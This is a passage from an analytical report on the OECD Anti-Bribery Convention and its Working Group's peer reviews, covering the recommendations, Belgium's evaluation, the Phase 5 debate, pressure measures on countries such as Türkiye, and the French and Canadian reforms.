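The best-known gap is small facilitation payments, such as $20 to a customs clerk who will not otherwise stamp a form. These payments are usually illegal where the clerk works, but the Convention does not require other countries to punish them. The OECD Commentaries call them "corrosive" but conclude that making them a crime elsewhere would be neither practical nor effective. This is reasonable for $20 payments, since no prosecutor in Berlin or Tokyo will pursue them. But the Commentaries do not define "small", and a company that pays thousands of clerks may spend a lot in total. The Convention's main loophole also appears only in the Commentaries, which states never ratified, and not in the treaty itself.

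Pieth and colleagues give a legal reason why the Convention leaves out the official who takes the bribe. A state can decide whom its own companies may not pay, but it can hardly decide, against another country's wishes, who counts as that country's official and then put him on trial. A practical argument was that companies are easier to reach than foreign ministers, and that officials would find bribes much harder to get if every major exporter refused to pay. This argument works only if nearly all the large exporters take part. The treaty also excludes bribes between private companies. The Working Group considered adding them before 2009 but could not agree.

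The treaty has no penalty for states that fail to enforce their laws, and any Party can withdraw by giving a year's notice. Article 12 requires the Parties to "co-operate in carrying out a programme of systematic follow-up", normally in the Working Group. It does not describe the programme, and the Commentaries refer to the Revised Recommendation of 1997 for that. Parties therefore have a binding duty to take part in reviews whose content comes from a non-binding text. A government that dislikes the reviews cannot move them elsewhere without a consensus of the Parties.

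### The recommendations of 2009 and 2021

After the first rounds of reviews, the Working Group had found many problems that the treaty did not clearly address. It quickly decided against amending the treaty or adding a protocol. Instead, the Council replaced its 1997 recommendation with the *Recommendation of the Council for Further Combating Bribery of Foreign Public Officials* (2009) on 26 November 2009, and adopted a longer version on 26 November 2021.

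| Subject | Texts of 1997 | 2009 | 2021 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Company liability | Each Party must establish it | Should not depend on convicting an individual | Companies should not escape it by merging or restructuring |
| Small facilitation payments | Not an offence | Review policy, and encourage companies to stop them | Much the same |
| Whistleblowers | Encourage companies to protect staff who refuse to break the rules | Measures to ensure that people report bribery | Legal protection and remedies against retaliation |
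| Settlements without a trial | No provision | No provision | Clear criteria, published reasons and oversight |
| Compliance programmes | Encourage internal controls | Detailed guidance for companies | Rewards for good programmes, but no automatic immunity |

Under the 2009 guidance on company liability, country Z should no longer wait for the manager's conviction. Country Y may continue to look only at senior managers, but it should also hold the company liable when they fail to prevent a junior employee from bribing. Gordon and Hickman had pointed out that neither the Convention nor the 2009 text expressly dealt with a company that changes its legal identity, a gap that the 2021 rule on mergers filled.

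The sections on whistleblowers and settlements changed most in 2021. Under the new text, countries should protect anyone who reports suspected bribery on reasonable grounds in connection with their work, including former employees and some job applicants. An employer that dismisses such a person should have to prove that the report was not the reason. This helps a great deal because employees can rarely prove a manager's motive.

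The 2021 text recommends that countries consider using negotiated settlements, which it calls non-trial resolutions, subject to conditions. Where appropriate, prosecutors should publish the main facts, the penalty and the reasons for it. A settlement with a company should not protect the managers who paid the bribe or prevent other countries from investigating. The text also cautiously addresses the officials who take bribes. For instance, it suggests that embassies help companies that face demands for bribes.

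### Whether this is a way round ratification

The Working Group reviews countries on the recommendations as well as on the treaty, and the 2021 Recommendation restates their duty under Article 12 to co-operate in these reviews. A state that joins the Convention today must also accept that Recommendation and three others, on tax, export credits and development aid. Governments have added many duties this way since 1997 without asking their parliaments to ratify them.

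The main argument for using a recommendation instead of amending the Convention is speed. Under Article 16, an amendment normally takes effect only after every Party has ratified it. Ireland, the last of the original signatories to ratify the Convention, did so in September 2003, nearly six years after the signing. A protocol could have started with fewer countries, but then some exporters would have faced stricter rules than others, which the Convention was meant to end. The 2021 Recommendation applied to all 44 Parties at once. However, the Working Group's review, which began in March 2018, took more than three and a half years, much longer than the treaty negotiations.

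The objection that this bypasses parliaments has some force. A parliament that ratified Article 2 in 1999 agreed to make companies liable according to its own legal principles, and ten years later officials in Paris agreed on what those principles should allow. The objection is stronger because country reports combine legal failings with political advice, and a newspaper is unlikely to separate them. But parliaments still have to pass the laws needed to imprison anyone or protect a whistleblower, and they can refuse. The OECD says that several parts of a French law that dealt with compliance measures reflected pressure from the Working Group, but French legislators had to vote for them.

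The Convention still needs to be binding because courts and ministries need a legal basis to extradite a suspect or give foreign prosecutors access to bank records, and a recommendation would not usually provide one. For most other purposes, the Convention and the recommendations differ less than their legal status suggests, since a state that ignores either faces little more than criticism from the other Parties.

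On balance, combining a binding treaty with non-binding recommendations seems to be a strength. The recommendations let the Parties correct a treaty they wrote in a hurry, using what they learned from examining one another. But the recommendations have worked mainly where governments already more or less agreed. The OECD's two-page summary *The 2021 Recommendation on Anti-Bribery* claims that all Parties had criminalised foreign bribery and legislated on company liability within twenty years. Over a slightly longer period, the same governments failed to ban small facilitation payments, even in a non-binding text.

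## How a country evaluation works

Every Party must co-operate in reviews, but the Convention leaves the details to the Working Group. The OECD (2023) sets out the current rules in its guide to Phase 4, the fourth round of evaluations. Belgium's latest evaluation, which the group adopted in March 2025, shows how they work. The group had criticised Belgium for some of the same failings in 2013, so readers can see which ones the country fixed.

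### What each phase tests

Every Party starts with Phase 1, which tests the text of its law. Two other Parties lead the examination, which the OECD (2024) describes as partly self-evaluation and partly mutual evaluation. They might check, for example, whether the law covers a bribe that the official refused.

Phase 2 tests whether the country applies its law. The OECD's Phase 2 guidelines allowed examiners to spend up to a week in the country meeting officials, companies and civil society. A visit can reveal problems that don't appear in the text of the law, such as prosecutors who have never heard of the offence. Phase 3 focuses on enforcement and on earlier recommendations that the country has not carried out. Phase 4, which began in 2016, also covers enforcement, but Geromel, an OECD legal analyst, describes its issues as "tailored to specific country needs" in *The OECD Working Group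 on Bribery*.

The focus moved because reviewers had less and less to learn from statutes. In 1999 they had little else to examine, since most Parties' laws were new and unused. Most Parties now have laws broadly in line with the Convention, according to *Designing Phase 5 of the OECD anti-bribery monitoring cycle* (2026), by Nicola Bonucci, the OECD's former legal director, and Juliana Maia Daniel, a Brazilian lawyer. But a good law does not guarantee enforcement. By the end of 2024, sixteen Parties had still not reported a single sanction for foreign bribery, according to the OECD's *5 key data insights on how the world's largest economies are combatting international corruption* (2026).

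Tailoring keeps the reports shorter, because examiners can leave out minor matters and those that caused no trouble before, but it also makes countries' reports harder to compare. The OECD guide defines equal treatment as equitable rather than identical, which is sensible but gives a government more room to argue that its circumstances are special. Tailoring has not made the process quick, either. The group planned to finish Phase 4 in five to seven years, but it adopted its report on Latvia, listed by the OECD (2026), ten years after the phase began.

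### Choosing the examiners

Two Parties act as lead examiners for each evaluation. Where possible, one should have a legal system similar to that of the country under review, and one should have taken part in its previous evaluation. Each normally sends two experts, and at least one of them should ideally be a law enforcement official who has worked on corruption. The examiners' governments pay for their travel, while the country under review pays for hosting the visit and answering the questions.

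Belgium's examiners came from Canada and from France, which shares much of Belgium's legal tradition. According to the OECD's *Phase 4 Report on Belgium* (2025), Canada sent a justice ministry lawyer and a senior lawyer from the prosecution service who co-ordinates settlements with companies. France sent a senior financial prosecutor and a treasury official. Two analysts from the OECD secretariat completed the team. Prosecutors are useful on the team because they can judge whether a Belgian colleague is describing a real obstacle or making an excuse.

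Over a full cycle, each Party is supposed to examine two others, and every examiner is examined in turn. Soulier Avocats' *Fighting foreign bribery* records, for example, that Canada examined France together with Switzerland. Reciprocal reviews could encourage governments to go easy on one another, but a government that has just been through a hard review has little reason to be lenient with the next one.

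The rules offer some protection against leniency. The secretariat writes the first draft, and if it thinks the examiners have treated an issue differently from earlier reviews, it must point this out to the whole group. According to the guide, this is especially important when an examiner's own country handles the issue the same way as the country under review. French examiners, for example, would find it awkward to criticise a Belgian practice that France also follows.

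### Questions and the visit

The standard timetable lasts 39 weeks. In practice it takes longer, because weeks with Working Group meetings and public holidays do not count.

| Week | Step |
|---|---|
| 0 | The secretariat asks the other Parties about their dealings with the country |
| 6 | The country receives the questionnaires |
| 14 | The country's answers are due |
| 20 | The examiners visit |
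| 26 | The lead examiners receive the secretariat's draft |
| 30 | The country receives the draft and has three weeks to comment |
| 36 | The draft goes to all the Parties |
| 39 | The Working Group debates the report |

An evaluation starts with information from other governments, which know things about a country that it may not volunteer. For example, a Swiss prosecutor who has waited three years for Belgian bank records can report this before the examiners write their questions. The country then answers a standard questionnaire on how it detects foreign bribery, enforces the law and holds companies liable, along with extra questions about its own weak points. Meanwhile, the OECD publishes a call for written submissions from companies and civil society, and for volunteers to meet the examiners.

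The visit lasts two to four days. The examiners meet prosecutors, judges, members of parliament, companies, lawyers, journalists and campaigners in a series of panels. The government must make available every official the examiners ask for, and must do its best to get participants from outside government to attend. It should also take reasonable steps to provide at least one senior representative.

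Much of the value of the visit comes from comparing different agencies' answers. For example, the police might say that tax inspectors regularly alert them to suspicious payments, while the inspectors cannot remember doing so. Neither agency would have mentioned this discrepancy in the questionnaire. The examiners also ask prosecutors to talk through real cases, including failed ones, to find out which techniques they used and what obstacles they faced.

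The visit has two weaknesses. A country need not disclose information that its laws protect, and the published report must leave out confidential details and anything about ongoing cases, so readers may never see some of the strongest evidence. Government officials may also sit in on the panels with companies and campaigners, and although they should not intervene, a lawyer whose clients depend on the local prosecutor may not speak freely in front of them.

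### The draft and the debate

After the visit, the secretariat drafts a report and the lead examiners revise it. The country can correct mistakes and list its disagreements, but the guide warns that this is not a chance to rewrite the text. If the two examining countries disagree with each other, the draft must record the dispute for the Working Group to settle.

The group then discusses the report three times during one plenary meeting, which usually lasts four days. The first reading covers the substance. At the second, the group considers the recommendations, the summary and the press release, and decides whether the country needs extra monitoring. At the third, it adopts everything. Between readings, the examiners and the country meet separately to work on the wording. Two further Parties serve as "facilitators" and are expected to discuss the draft in depth, presumably because other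 delegations might not read it closely. In March 2025 the group also had business concerning eleven other countries, according to the OECD's *Public Summary Record* (2025).

The Working Group adopts reports by consensus minus one, which means that any Party except the country under review can block a report. The reviewed country does have a right to have its views fully recorded in the text. Under ordinary consensus, Belgium could have blocked the report on itself until the others removed whatever embarrassed it.

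Under the rule, any of the other Parties can still object, so a country with one ally could in principle stop its report or get it softened. The country can also argue for milder language in its written comments, at a preparatory meeting and between the readings. The debates are confidential, so outsiders cannot compare the first draft with the final one to see how much these arguments achieved. But the published reports are often blunt, which suggests that governments do not routinely protect one another from criticism.

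The OECD publishes the report as soon as possible after its adoption. Within two months, the country must put at least the summary, the recommendations and the press release on a government website in a national language. The local press covered the Belgian findings, for instance in Belga News Agency's *OECD: Belgium must strengthen fight against foreign bribery*.

### What the examiners found in Belgium

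The OECD (2025) announced that Belgium had successfully completed only three foreign bribery cases since its previous evaluation in 2013. Courts had convicted five individuals, and no company had received a penalty. The examiners found that every stage, from investigation to trial, had too little money and too few staff. Companies had little incentive to set up compliance programmes or report their own wrongdoing. Belgium also did not publish the outcomes of its cases, so other companies could not learn from them.

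The group credited Belgium for several changes to its laws. Prosecutors no longer have to pursue or convict an individual before a company can be liable, so a company can no longer escape liability because a manager fled, as the one in country Z did in the earlier example. Belgium had also made it easier to prosecute companies for what their foreign subsidiaries do, and had introduced good protection for whistleblowers. A 2024 law gave prosecutors more time to bring bribery cases. It also interrupts the time limit once a case goes to the trial court. The extra time helps because evidence of bribery often has to come from abroad, and a defendant may escape by outlasting the deadline.

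These reforms took a long time. The group had asked for changes to company liability in Phase 2, and it repeated the request in 2013. In 2016 it was still concerned that the Belgian authorities rarely acted on their own initiative, and no court had yet ruled on foreign bribery by a Belgian person or company, according to the OECD (2016). The OECD's *Phase 3 Evaluation of Belgium* (2018) records that the group demanded an extra written report in December 2017 on company liability, time limits and whistleblowers. All three appear among the improvements of 2025. This does not prove that the reviews caused the reforms, since Belgium may have had other reasons for them, but the group had identified the right problems and kept returning to them.

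The group had much less success in getting Belgium to fund enforcement. The 2013 press release was titled *Belgium should address flagrant lack of resources for fighting foreign bribery*, and twelve years later the shortage was still the main obstacle. Parliament can satisfy the examiners by passing a law once, but it has to fund investigators every year from a budget with many other demands on it. The group now recommends that Belgium increase these resources and ring-fence them, so that nobody can move them to other work.

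The group also wants Belgium to improve its system of negotiated settlements and publish clear guidelines for prosecutors, which may be politically difficult. Some Belgian critics have long attacked settlements as "class justice" for people who can afford to pay. JD Supra's *Belgian authorities widen crackdown on corruption, social fraud and environmental crime* describes proposals, not yet enacted, to bar prominent public figures from using them. The recommendation is compatible with these proposals, because the guidelines could exclude such figures, but a minister who made settlements easier would have to justify the change.

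Belgium must report in writing in March 2027, answering every recommendation and explaining any failure to act. The lead examiners will propose a grade for each recommendation (implemented, partially implemented or not implemented), and the whole group will decide. The OECD will then publish Belgium's report with the group's conclusions as a cover note. If Belgium later makes further changes, it can ask for a better grade on a recommendation, normally no more than once every two years. The group has a list of stronger measures for countries that keep falling short.

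### What the Working Group can see

The Working Group gets much of its information from the governments it examines, which report how many people and companies they have investigated, prosecuted and punished for foreign bribery. These figures are fairly reliable for convictions, which are difficult to invent, but much less useful for finding out what a government has not done.

The Working Group on Bribery keeps an internal list of foreign bribery allegations and cases, known as the Matrix. Many entries start with press reports. Examiners can take an allegation from the list and ask the country's prosecutors whether they opened an investigation and, if not, why. The guide explains that examiners may need names and details. Article 5 forbids a suspect's identity from influencing a decision, and examiners cannot check this without knowing who the suspect is. Where data protection or secrecy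 laws restrict disclosure, the country can provide the information orally or without names.

The Matrix's accuracy depends on updates from countries. At the March 2025 plenary, 15 countries, including Belgium, reported on recent developments. The chair encouraged more countries to send updates and new cases in writing, and to request the deletion of entries where appropriate. Some allegations turn out to be false and should be removed. But governments also have an interest in removing entries that make them look inactive, so somebody has to check the reasons for each request.

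The secretariat also presented a new country monitoring dashboard at that meeting. It planned to publish the dashboard on the OECD website in the second quarter of 2025 and update it after each plenary. Outsiders should then no longer have to search through years of separate reports. However, Bonucci and Daniel still described the dashboard as a pilot in August 2026.

Non-enforcement is hard to detect because a country may have no bribery cases either because its companies don't bribe or because its prosecutors don't investigate. Suppose, hypothetically, that companies from a small country pay two bribes a year and that diligent prosecutors have a 5 per cent chance of uncovering each one. The chance that they uncover none of the 20 bribes paid over ten years is 0.95 to the power of 20, or about 36 per cent, so examiners can conclude very little about this country from a decade without a case.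 If companies from a large exporter pay 40 bribes a year, diligent prosecutors would almost certainly uncover some of the 400 paid over the same period. But nobody knows how many bribes a country's companies pay, so examiners usually cannot do this calculation.

Allegations help because examiners can use them without knowing the total number of bribes. If newspapers have reported ten plausible cases and prosecutors have opened none, the examiners have good grounds for criticism. Allegations are less useful where journalists are weak or afraid of libel laws. A country with a timid press may look better than one with a lively press, even if its companies bribe more.

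Statistics also lag behind enforcement. A settlement in 2026 may come from an investigation that began in 2018, so a government that stops opening cases today can keep reporting penalties for years. In January 2026, the OECD published figures up to the end of 2024, and its previous release covered the period up to 2021. Bonucci and Daniel therefore argue that the group should regularly compare official figures with information from the press, lawyers and campaigners, rather than relying on outsiders mainly during country visits.

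### How other anti-corruption reviews differ

Transparency International has called the OECD's review system the "gold standard" of monitoring, a description the OECD often quotes. The claim is easier to assess by comparing the system with two other reviews, one under the UN Convention against Corruption and the other by GRECO, the Council of Europe's anti-corruption body. Both cover corruption more broadly, and many countries go through all three.

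The UN review depends much more on the consent of the country under review. That country and the reviewers have to agree on the final report, so the country can in effect veto the wording. States also decide whether to publish the full version. By November 2025 only 13 states had put all their review documents on the UN's website, and three others had split them between that site and their own, according to *Key recommendations for strengthening the next phase of the Implementation Review Mechanism* (2025) by the UNCAC Coalition, a network of campaigning organisations. The coalition also urged the UN to use data and results to examine how anti-corruption measures work in practice, something OECD examiners have done since Phase 2.

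The OECD and UN reviews also differ in their meeting records. The OECD's summary of March 2025 names countries that missed deadlines or made little progress. According to the UNCAC Coalition (2026), the UN's practice is not to link particular statements to named countries. States have since adopted the documents for the second phase of the UN review at a special session (Huter 2026, *Coalition Welcomes The Adoption Of The Documents For The Next Phase*). The new phase will again use a self-assessment checklist, which *Key Recommendations for a User-friendly, Comprehensive Self-Assessment Checklist* (UNCAC Coalition 2026) calls critically important to the reviews.

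GRECO is closer to the OECD model, but it asks a government's permission before publishing a report. Belgium has agreed each time in the current round, though a government with more to hide could refuse. The three reports listed in GRECO's *Addendum au Deuxième Rapport de Conformité* came out about seven weeks after they were adopted. The round covers senior members of the executive and law enforcement agencies, so it does not test whether Belgium prosecutes companies that bribe abroad. GRECO does follow up for years, however. It adopted this evaluation in December 2019, and Belgium had to report again by 30 November 2026, according to The Brussels Times' *Belgium warned over corruption in police and politics*.

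The OECD review has the strictest publication rules of the three and examines foreign bribery cases most closely. This is partly because fewer countries have accepted it. Nearly every state has joined the UN convention, including China and India, which are not Parties to the OECD Convention. Fewer would probably have joined if it had required a review that no government could block or keep secret.

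### The dispute over Phase 5

The Working Group is now deciding how to run its next round. The OECD (2026) held a public survey from 30 April to 25 May 2026, which drew 99 responses. On 24 June, 48 outside participants met delegations from all 46 Parties and from Ukraine, which has joined the group but is still acceding to the Convention. The fullest public account comes from Bonucci and Daniel, who took part and argued for their own proposals. They do not say who expressed which views, so it is hard to tell which governments support what.

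Money limits every option. Bonucci and Daniel report that several Parties are tired of overlapping reviews by different organisations and that budgets are tight. According to the record of the March 2025 plenary, France announced a voluntary contribution to the group's budget, and Canada and the United Kingdom asked how to fund the chair's travel.

Giving countries with a good record a lighter review would save money. There is broad support for adapting reviews further to each country, but Bonucci and Daniel warn against relying on past performance. The United States, historically the most active enforcer, has recently reduced both its foreign bribery cases and its involvement in the group. A lighter review based on its record would have relaxed scrutiny just as this change began. The group can already ask any Party for an extra report at any time, which reduces this danger, but it first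 has to notice the change, which appears late in official statistics. The proposal to judge countries by their current direction therefore seems right, even though it saves less money.

Bonucci and Daniel also suggest that each Party should state its priorities and enforcement goals for the next cycle, so that examiners can later check whether it met them. They admit that such commitments are easy to make and hard to test. Examiners could easily check a promise to hire ten investigators by 2028, but governments will probably prefer promises like "strengthen investigations", which would be nearly worthless. A government might also set itself modest goals and then cite its success in meeting them, so Bonucci and Daniel want these commitments to supplement the examination of past conduct, not replace it.

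Comparisons between countries were more controversial. Some participants worried that short country profiles would turn into league tables, which governments resist and can manipulate. A government could climb a table based on the number of cases by bringing several small prosecutions while leaving its largest exporter alone. Bonucci and Daniel prefer reports that compare how countries handle a particular problem. These would cause fewer quarrels but put less pressure on any one government, and in the two-country example each exporter needed to know whether its competitor was really enforcing the rules. Participants also asked the OECD to publish enforcement data separately for each year, which would at least let outsiders see sooner when a country's enforcement slows, without any official ranking.

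A more basic problem is that in some countries, people who tell examiners about weak enforcement risk retaliation. The present rules do little to protect them, since the OECD publishes written submissions and officials may attend the panels with outsiders. Bonucci and Daniel propose that organisations such as Transparency International and the International Bar Association collect information and pass it to the secretariat before each plenary. This would cost little and could hide the source's name. However, examiners could no longer question the source directly, and in a small country the details of a case may identify who reported it.

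The group also has to choose which subjects to cover. Bonucci and Daniel would like it to pay more attention to officials who demand bribes and to the lawyers and accountants who help arrange them. They think the most important choice may be how much weight to give to cases that several countries settle together, where prosecutors have to decide who gets what share of the penalty. Each extra subject adds work to a review that already takes most of a year.

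As of late November 2026, the OECD had not announced a design for Phase 5, and the Working Group was due to meet again on 8–11 December. The group decides by full consensus except when adopting country reports, according to the OECD's *Working Group on Bribery*, so a single Party could presumably block a stricter Phase 5. The reviews can continue without an agreement, because the basic procedure the Parties adopted in 2009 covers all later phases until they amend it. A government that wants weaker reviews therefore also needs the other Parties to agree.

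## Pressure on countries that fall short

The Working Group has no formal penalties, but it can make a country's inaction more tiresome for officials and more embarrassing for ministers. As a last resort, it can warn banks and business partners about the country's companies. The table lists the main measures, roughly from mildest to most severe. According to the OECD guide to Phase 4, the group can use them in any order and create new ones.

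| Measure | What happens | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Extra reports | The country reports more often, if necessary to every plenary | Germany, 2025 |
| Action plan | The government proposes a remedy for each failing, and the group judges the plan | Poland, 2024 |
| Letter | The chair writes to the responsible minister | Spain, 2025 |
| Diplomatic engagement | The group invites the country's ambassador to a plenary | Denmark, 2025 |
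| Monitoring sub-group | A few Parties follow the country closely and meet its officials | Hungary, 2025 |
| Technical mission | Experts visit to discuss obstacles and solutions | Japan, 2022 |
| High-level mission | The chair and several heads of delegation meet ministers | Peru, 2025 |
| Repeat evaluation | Examiners go through the worst failings again | Argentina, after Phase 3 |
| Public statement | The group announces its concern and asks for prompt action | Türkiye, 2022 |
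| Due diligence warning | The group advises others to check the country's companies more carefully | Türkiye, 2026 |

The group can also put an old recommendation on a public list of high priorities, or refuse to let a country advance to the next phase. A country that is refused remains under the monitoring of its last phase, and the OECD labels it a "non-complying" member. Repeat evaluations can take years. In June 2023 Argentina was still reporting on the repeat of its Phase 3 evaluation, according to the OECD record of that month's plenary.

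Many of these measures are meant to reach somebody more senior than the delegates in Paris. About half of the delegates come from justice ministries and prosecution services, and they cannot get a bill through parliament. A letter at least puts the complaint before a minister, and a high-level mission makes the minister answer it in person.

### The plenary of March 2025

The OECD record of the March 2025 plenary gives an idea of how often the group uses these measures. It asked ten of the eleven countries on the agenda besides Belgium for something further. (One was the United States, which had just paused enforcement of the FCPA.)

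The chair of the Working Group on Bribery was to write to the justice ministers of Spain and Norway. Spain had carried out some of the group's recommendations and ignored others, and must now report every year on its foreign bribery cases. Norway had made limited progress, and the group wanted more information about new laws, guidelines for prosecutors and the capacity of the country's economic crime agency. Norway usually does very well in rankings of honest government, so even countries with good reputations can receive these letters.

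Denmark was late with two follow-up reports. Its delegates apologised, but the group still invited the Danish ambassador to the June plenary. The group adopted its follow-up report on Denmark at that plenary (OECD, 2025). The invitation may well have helped, although producing a late report is much easier than carrying out a reform.

The OECD (2024) announced in December that Poland had not carried out the vast majority of the recommendations it received in 2022, and the Working Group on Bribery asked for an action plan. The following March, the group judged the plan insufficient and asked for a better one by June, with specific actions and dates.

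Poland had carried out some of the easier recommendations. Its financial intelligence unit had dealt with all those on money laundering, and the deputy prosecutor general had issued guidelines on investigating foreign bribery. Neither step depended on parliament. The group was most worried about political control of judges and prosecutors, and the justice minister was still also the chief prosecutor. Parliament had passed a law in July 2024 to make the council that represents judges more independent, but the president had blocked it from coming into force by referring it to the Constitutional Court.

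Hungary had more success with its revised action plan, which members of its monitoring sub-group assessed positively. Peru had received a high-level mission in January over the independence of its prosecutors and recent changes to its laws. Peru promised to address the group's concerns, and the group asked for written evidence in June.

Slovenia had been under pressure for longer. According to the OECD record, the group found in March 2023 that Slovenia had partially implemented 12 recommendations and had not implemented 19. It asked for another report a year later, and in February 2025 it sent a combined technical and high-level mission. Slovenia made a political commitment to new laws during the visit, and the group gave it until March 2026 to report on the results.

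The group agreed at this one meeting to send letters to three governments, the third being Hungary's. It uses this measure so often that the letters probably alarm few ministers, but sending them takes almost no effort. The public can now follow the measures on an OECD dashboard. The Anti-Corruption Portal's *Interactive Dashboard to Monitor Implementation of OECD Foreign Bribery Convention Launched* (2025) explains that a yellow dot means a measure on that subject has been pending for less than five years, and a red dot means it has been pending for longer.

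### Türkiye and the warning to business

Türkiye has faced many of these measures. In October 2014 the group criticised its rules on company liability, its lack of whistleblower protection and its prosecutors' weak independence. The same criticisms appeared in the 2017 follow-up report and in four additional reports over the next two years, according to the OECD's *Türkiye should immediately address long-standing key recommendations to fight foreign bribery* (2022). In March 2019 the group threatened to send a high-level mission to Ankara in 2020 unless Türkiye took concrete action by October, as Modern Diplomacy's *Turkey’s foreign bribery enforcement framework needs to be urgently strengthened* (2019) reported. Türkiye missed the deadline, and the mission took place in June 2021.

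None of this achieved much. The group evaluated Türkiye again in 2024 and made 71 recommendations. Two years later Türkiye had implemented 10 fully, 12 partially and 49 not at all, according to the Middle East Forum's *Organization for Economic Cooperation and Development Slams Turkey’s Lack of Foreign Bribery*. The Forum is an advocacy group hostile to the Turkish government, but the Turkish newspaper Yeni Asya's *OECD’den Türkiye’ye rüşvet uyarısı* gives the same figures. It adds that the 2026 follow-up report counted 23 allegations of foreign bribery against Turkish companies or citizens since 2000. The authorities never investigated 15 and closed six without charges, and the other two ended in acquittals. Three more allegations had appeared since 2024, and Türkiye reported no new investigation.

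On 9 July 2026 the group issued an uncommon due diligence warning about Turkey (Boguslawski, 2026, *Turkey gets rare OECD due-diligence warning over long-term anti-bribery failings*). The OECD (2026) advised that companies, development banks and governments may need to check Turkish companies more carefully before dealing with them. A German manufacturer looking for a Turkish partner, for example, might ask for more documents on the partner's agents and what it pays them. The advice is not binding. Under the rules, the group must warn a country confidentially at a plenary before warning it publicly, and a public warning stays in force until the group decides the country has dealt with the problem.

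Unlike the others, this measure could cost a country's exporters money. In the two-country example, a government gained 10 by not policing its exporters. If nervous banks and customers cost those exporters more than 10, the government would do better to police them, even if it did not mind the embarrassment. Honest Turkish companies will suffer along with corrupt ones, which is unfair but gives the honest ones a reason to lobby for better laws. The measure's obvious weakness is that the warning will not deter officials who want bribes from choosing bidders who may pay them.

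Türkiye must report on the group's main recommendations by December 2026, so it is too early to judge the effect. Years earlier, the group threatened British companies with similar treatment, and Britain then changed its law.

### What the delegates think

The political scientist Hortense Jongen asked participants in the reviews how well the reviews work. In 2015 she sent a survey to 192 delegates and OECD officials, almost everyone who had been involved in the group since January 2014. She received 74 responses, 66 of them from delegates. She also conducted 17 interviews between 2014 and 2020, all but two with delegates.

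| View of the Working Group | Share of those who answered |
|---|---|
| Without it, information on other countries' policies would be hard to get | 84.0% |
| It exerts peer pressure to a large extent or completely | 76.1% |
| It exerts public pressure to a large extent or completely | 51.4% |
| I feel under pressure to act on its recommendations (delegates) | 90.1% |
| It gives an accurate picture of countries to a large extent or completely | 72.2% |
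| It promotes mutual learning to a large extent or completely | Just under 70% |

The respondents thought the group was much better at putting pressure on governments through its own meetings than at rousing public pressure. In the interviews, delegates described tense meetings and feeling nervous before a review. One did not want their country to look less effective than a particular other member. Another said that delegates sometimes spend longer negotiating the press release than the report. Delegates particularly feared repeat evaluations, which take up the time of officials in several ministries. In several cases, the threat of further measures was enough to get countries to make at least some effort.

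The learning seems to have been useful too. Delegates heard how other countries had handled complicated cases, and prosecutors got to know the foreign colleagues whose help they would need. Respondents rated the group's technical assistance lower. New skills and contacts also don't help prosecutors much without funding for investigations.

Jongen concludes that political will decides whether this pressure leads to enforcement. Delegates feel the pressure personally, but colleagues in other ministries often do not. One delegate said it was hard to make the finance ministry or the accountants' association feel it. Another had informed the government of a negative report, which "hardly caused a stir". Several said foreign bribery had become a lower priority for their governments. Some countries also lacked money and staff, but Jongen points out that governments often choose how much to spend.

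A scandal can bring reform quickly. One delegate thought the best hope was a large foreign bribery case, after which governments would move fast. When such a case occurs, the group's old reports already list what is wrong with the law, and officials who wanted reform all along can use them to press reluctant colleagues.

The study measures participants' beliefs, and participants have reasons to think well of a process that takes up weeks of their time. Fewer than two in five replied, and those who did may have been the more enthusiastic ones. The delegates' doubts are therefore more convincing than their praise. Jongen did not survey the ministers and members of parliament whose will she found decisive. Her figures also cannot show whether the reviews changed any law, but what happened in France, Canada and Italy after critical reviews may help answer that.

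### France, 2012 to 2016

The group's review of France in October 2012 was scathing. In twelve years French courts had convicted only five defendants of foreign bribery, and the one company among them was pursuing an appeal that it later won. The group thought the authorities were far too passive for a country with so many large exporters. It asked for heavier fines, more independent prosecutors and fewer legal obstacles to prosecuting bribery abroad, such as the rule that the conduct generally had to be a crime in the other country as well.

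In December 2013 France raised the maximum fine for companies to €5 million, or up to twice the proceeds of the offence, and created a national financial prosecutor's office. The OECD Working Group on Bribery was still dissatisfied and issued a critical public statement in October 2014. In December 2016 France passed Sapin II, a law named after the finance minister, Michel Sapin. It requires companies with at least 500 employees and revenue above €100 million to run anti-corruption programmes, and it created an agency to inspect them. It also removed several obstacles to prosecuting bribery abroad and allowed companies to settle cases by paying a fine, without a conviction.

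French prosecutors have used these settlements in foreign bribery cases. In 2018, the bank Société Générale agreed to pay France €250 million over bribes in Libya. Bonucci and Daniel report another settlement, from late 2025, which France co-ordinated with Estonia and Ukraine.

The reforms fit the group's recommendations well, but France had other reasons for them. The 2013 law followed the resignation of the budget minister, Jérôme Cahuzac, who had hidden money in a Swiss bank account. Before Sapin II, American prosecutors had collected large fines from French companies, including $772 million from the engineering group Alstom in a December 2014 settlement. A French settlement procedure could keep such cases, and some of the money, in France. The government had dropped the procedure from the Sapin II bill after its legal advisers objected, but members of parliament put it back.

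The OECD's claim to have influenced Sapin II is plausible for the rules that only specialists would have noticed. A scandal over a minister's bank account, for example, would not have prompted the rule about foreign law. The group probably influenced the content of the reforms more than their timing.

### Canada, 2011 to 2026

When the group reviewed Canada in March 2011, the country had convicted one company of foreign bribery and fined it C$25,000. Canadian courts generally could not try a Canadian for a bribe that had no real connection with Canadian territory, and the offence covered only for-profit businesses. The group asked Canada to close both gaps, give prosecutors more resources and make sure economic interests did not influence their decisions.

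Canada closed both gaps in June 2013 with a law that also raised the maximum prison sentence from five years to fourteen and made it a crime to falsify books to hide a foreign bribe. Again, a scandal had come between the OECD's criticism and the reform. In April 2012 police searched the offices of SNC-Lavalin, a large Montreal engineering company, and a year later the World Bank barred one of the company's subsidiaries from its projects for up to ten years. The government might have changed the law without the OECD, but closing the same two gaps would then have been a coincidence.

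The SNC-Lavalin affair then tested the recommendation about economic interests. In February 2015 police charged the company with fraud and with paying about C$48 million in bribes in Libya. A conviction could have barred it from federal contracts for ten years, and it lobbied for a law allowing settlements. Parliament passed one in 2018. The law closely followed Article 5 of the Convention and forbade prosecutors to consider the national economic interest when deciding whether to settle a foreign bribery case. The director of public prosecutions declined to negotiate with the company.

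In February 2019 a newspaper reported that Prime Minister Justin Trudeau's office had pressed Attorney General Jody Wilson-Raybould to overrule the prosecutors. She had refused and then lost her post in a reshuffle, and she left the cabinet soon after the report. Trudeau said he had been trying to protect jobs. In March the Working Group publicly expressed concern and said it would follow the matter closely. In August Canada's ethics commissioner found that Trudeau had broken the law on conflicts of interest. In December a division of the company pleaded guilty to fraud and accepted a fine of C$280 million, and prosecutors dropped the bribery charge.

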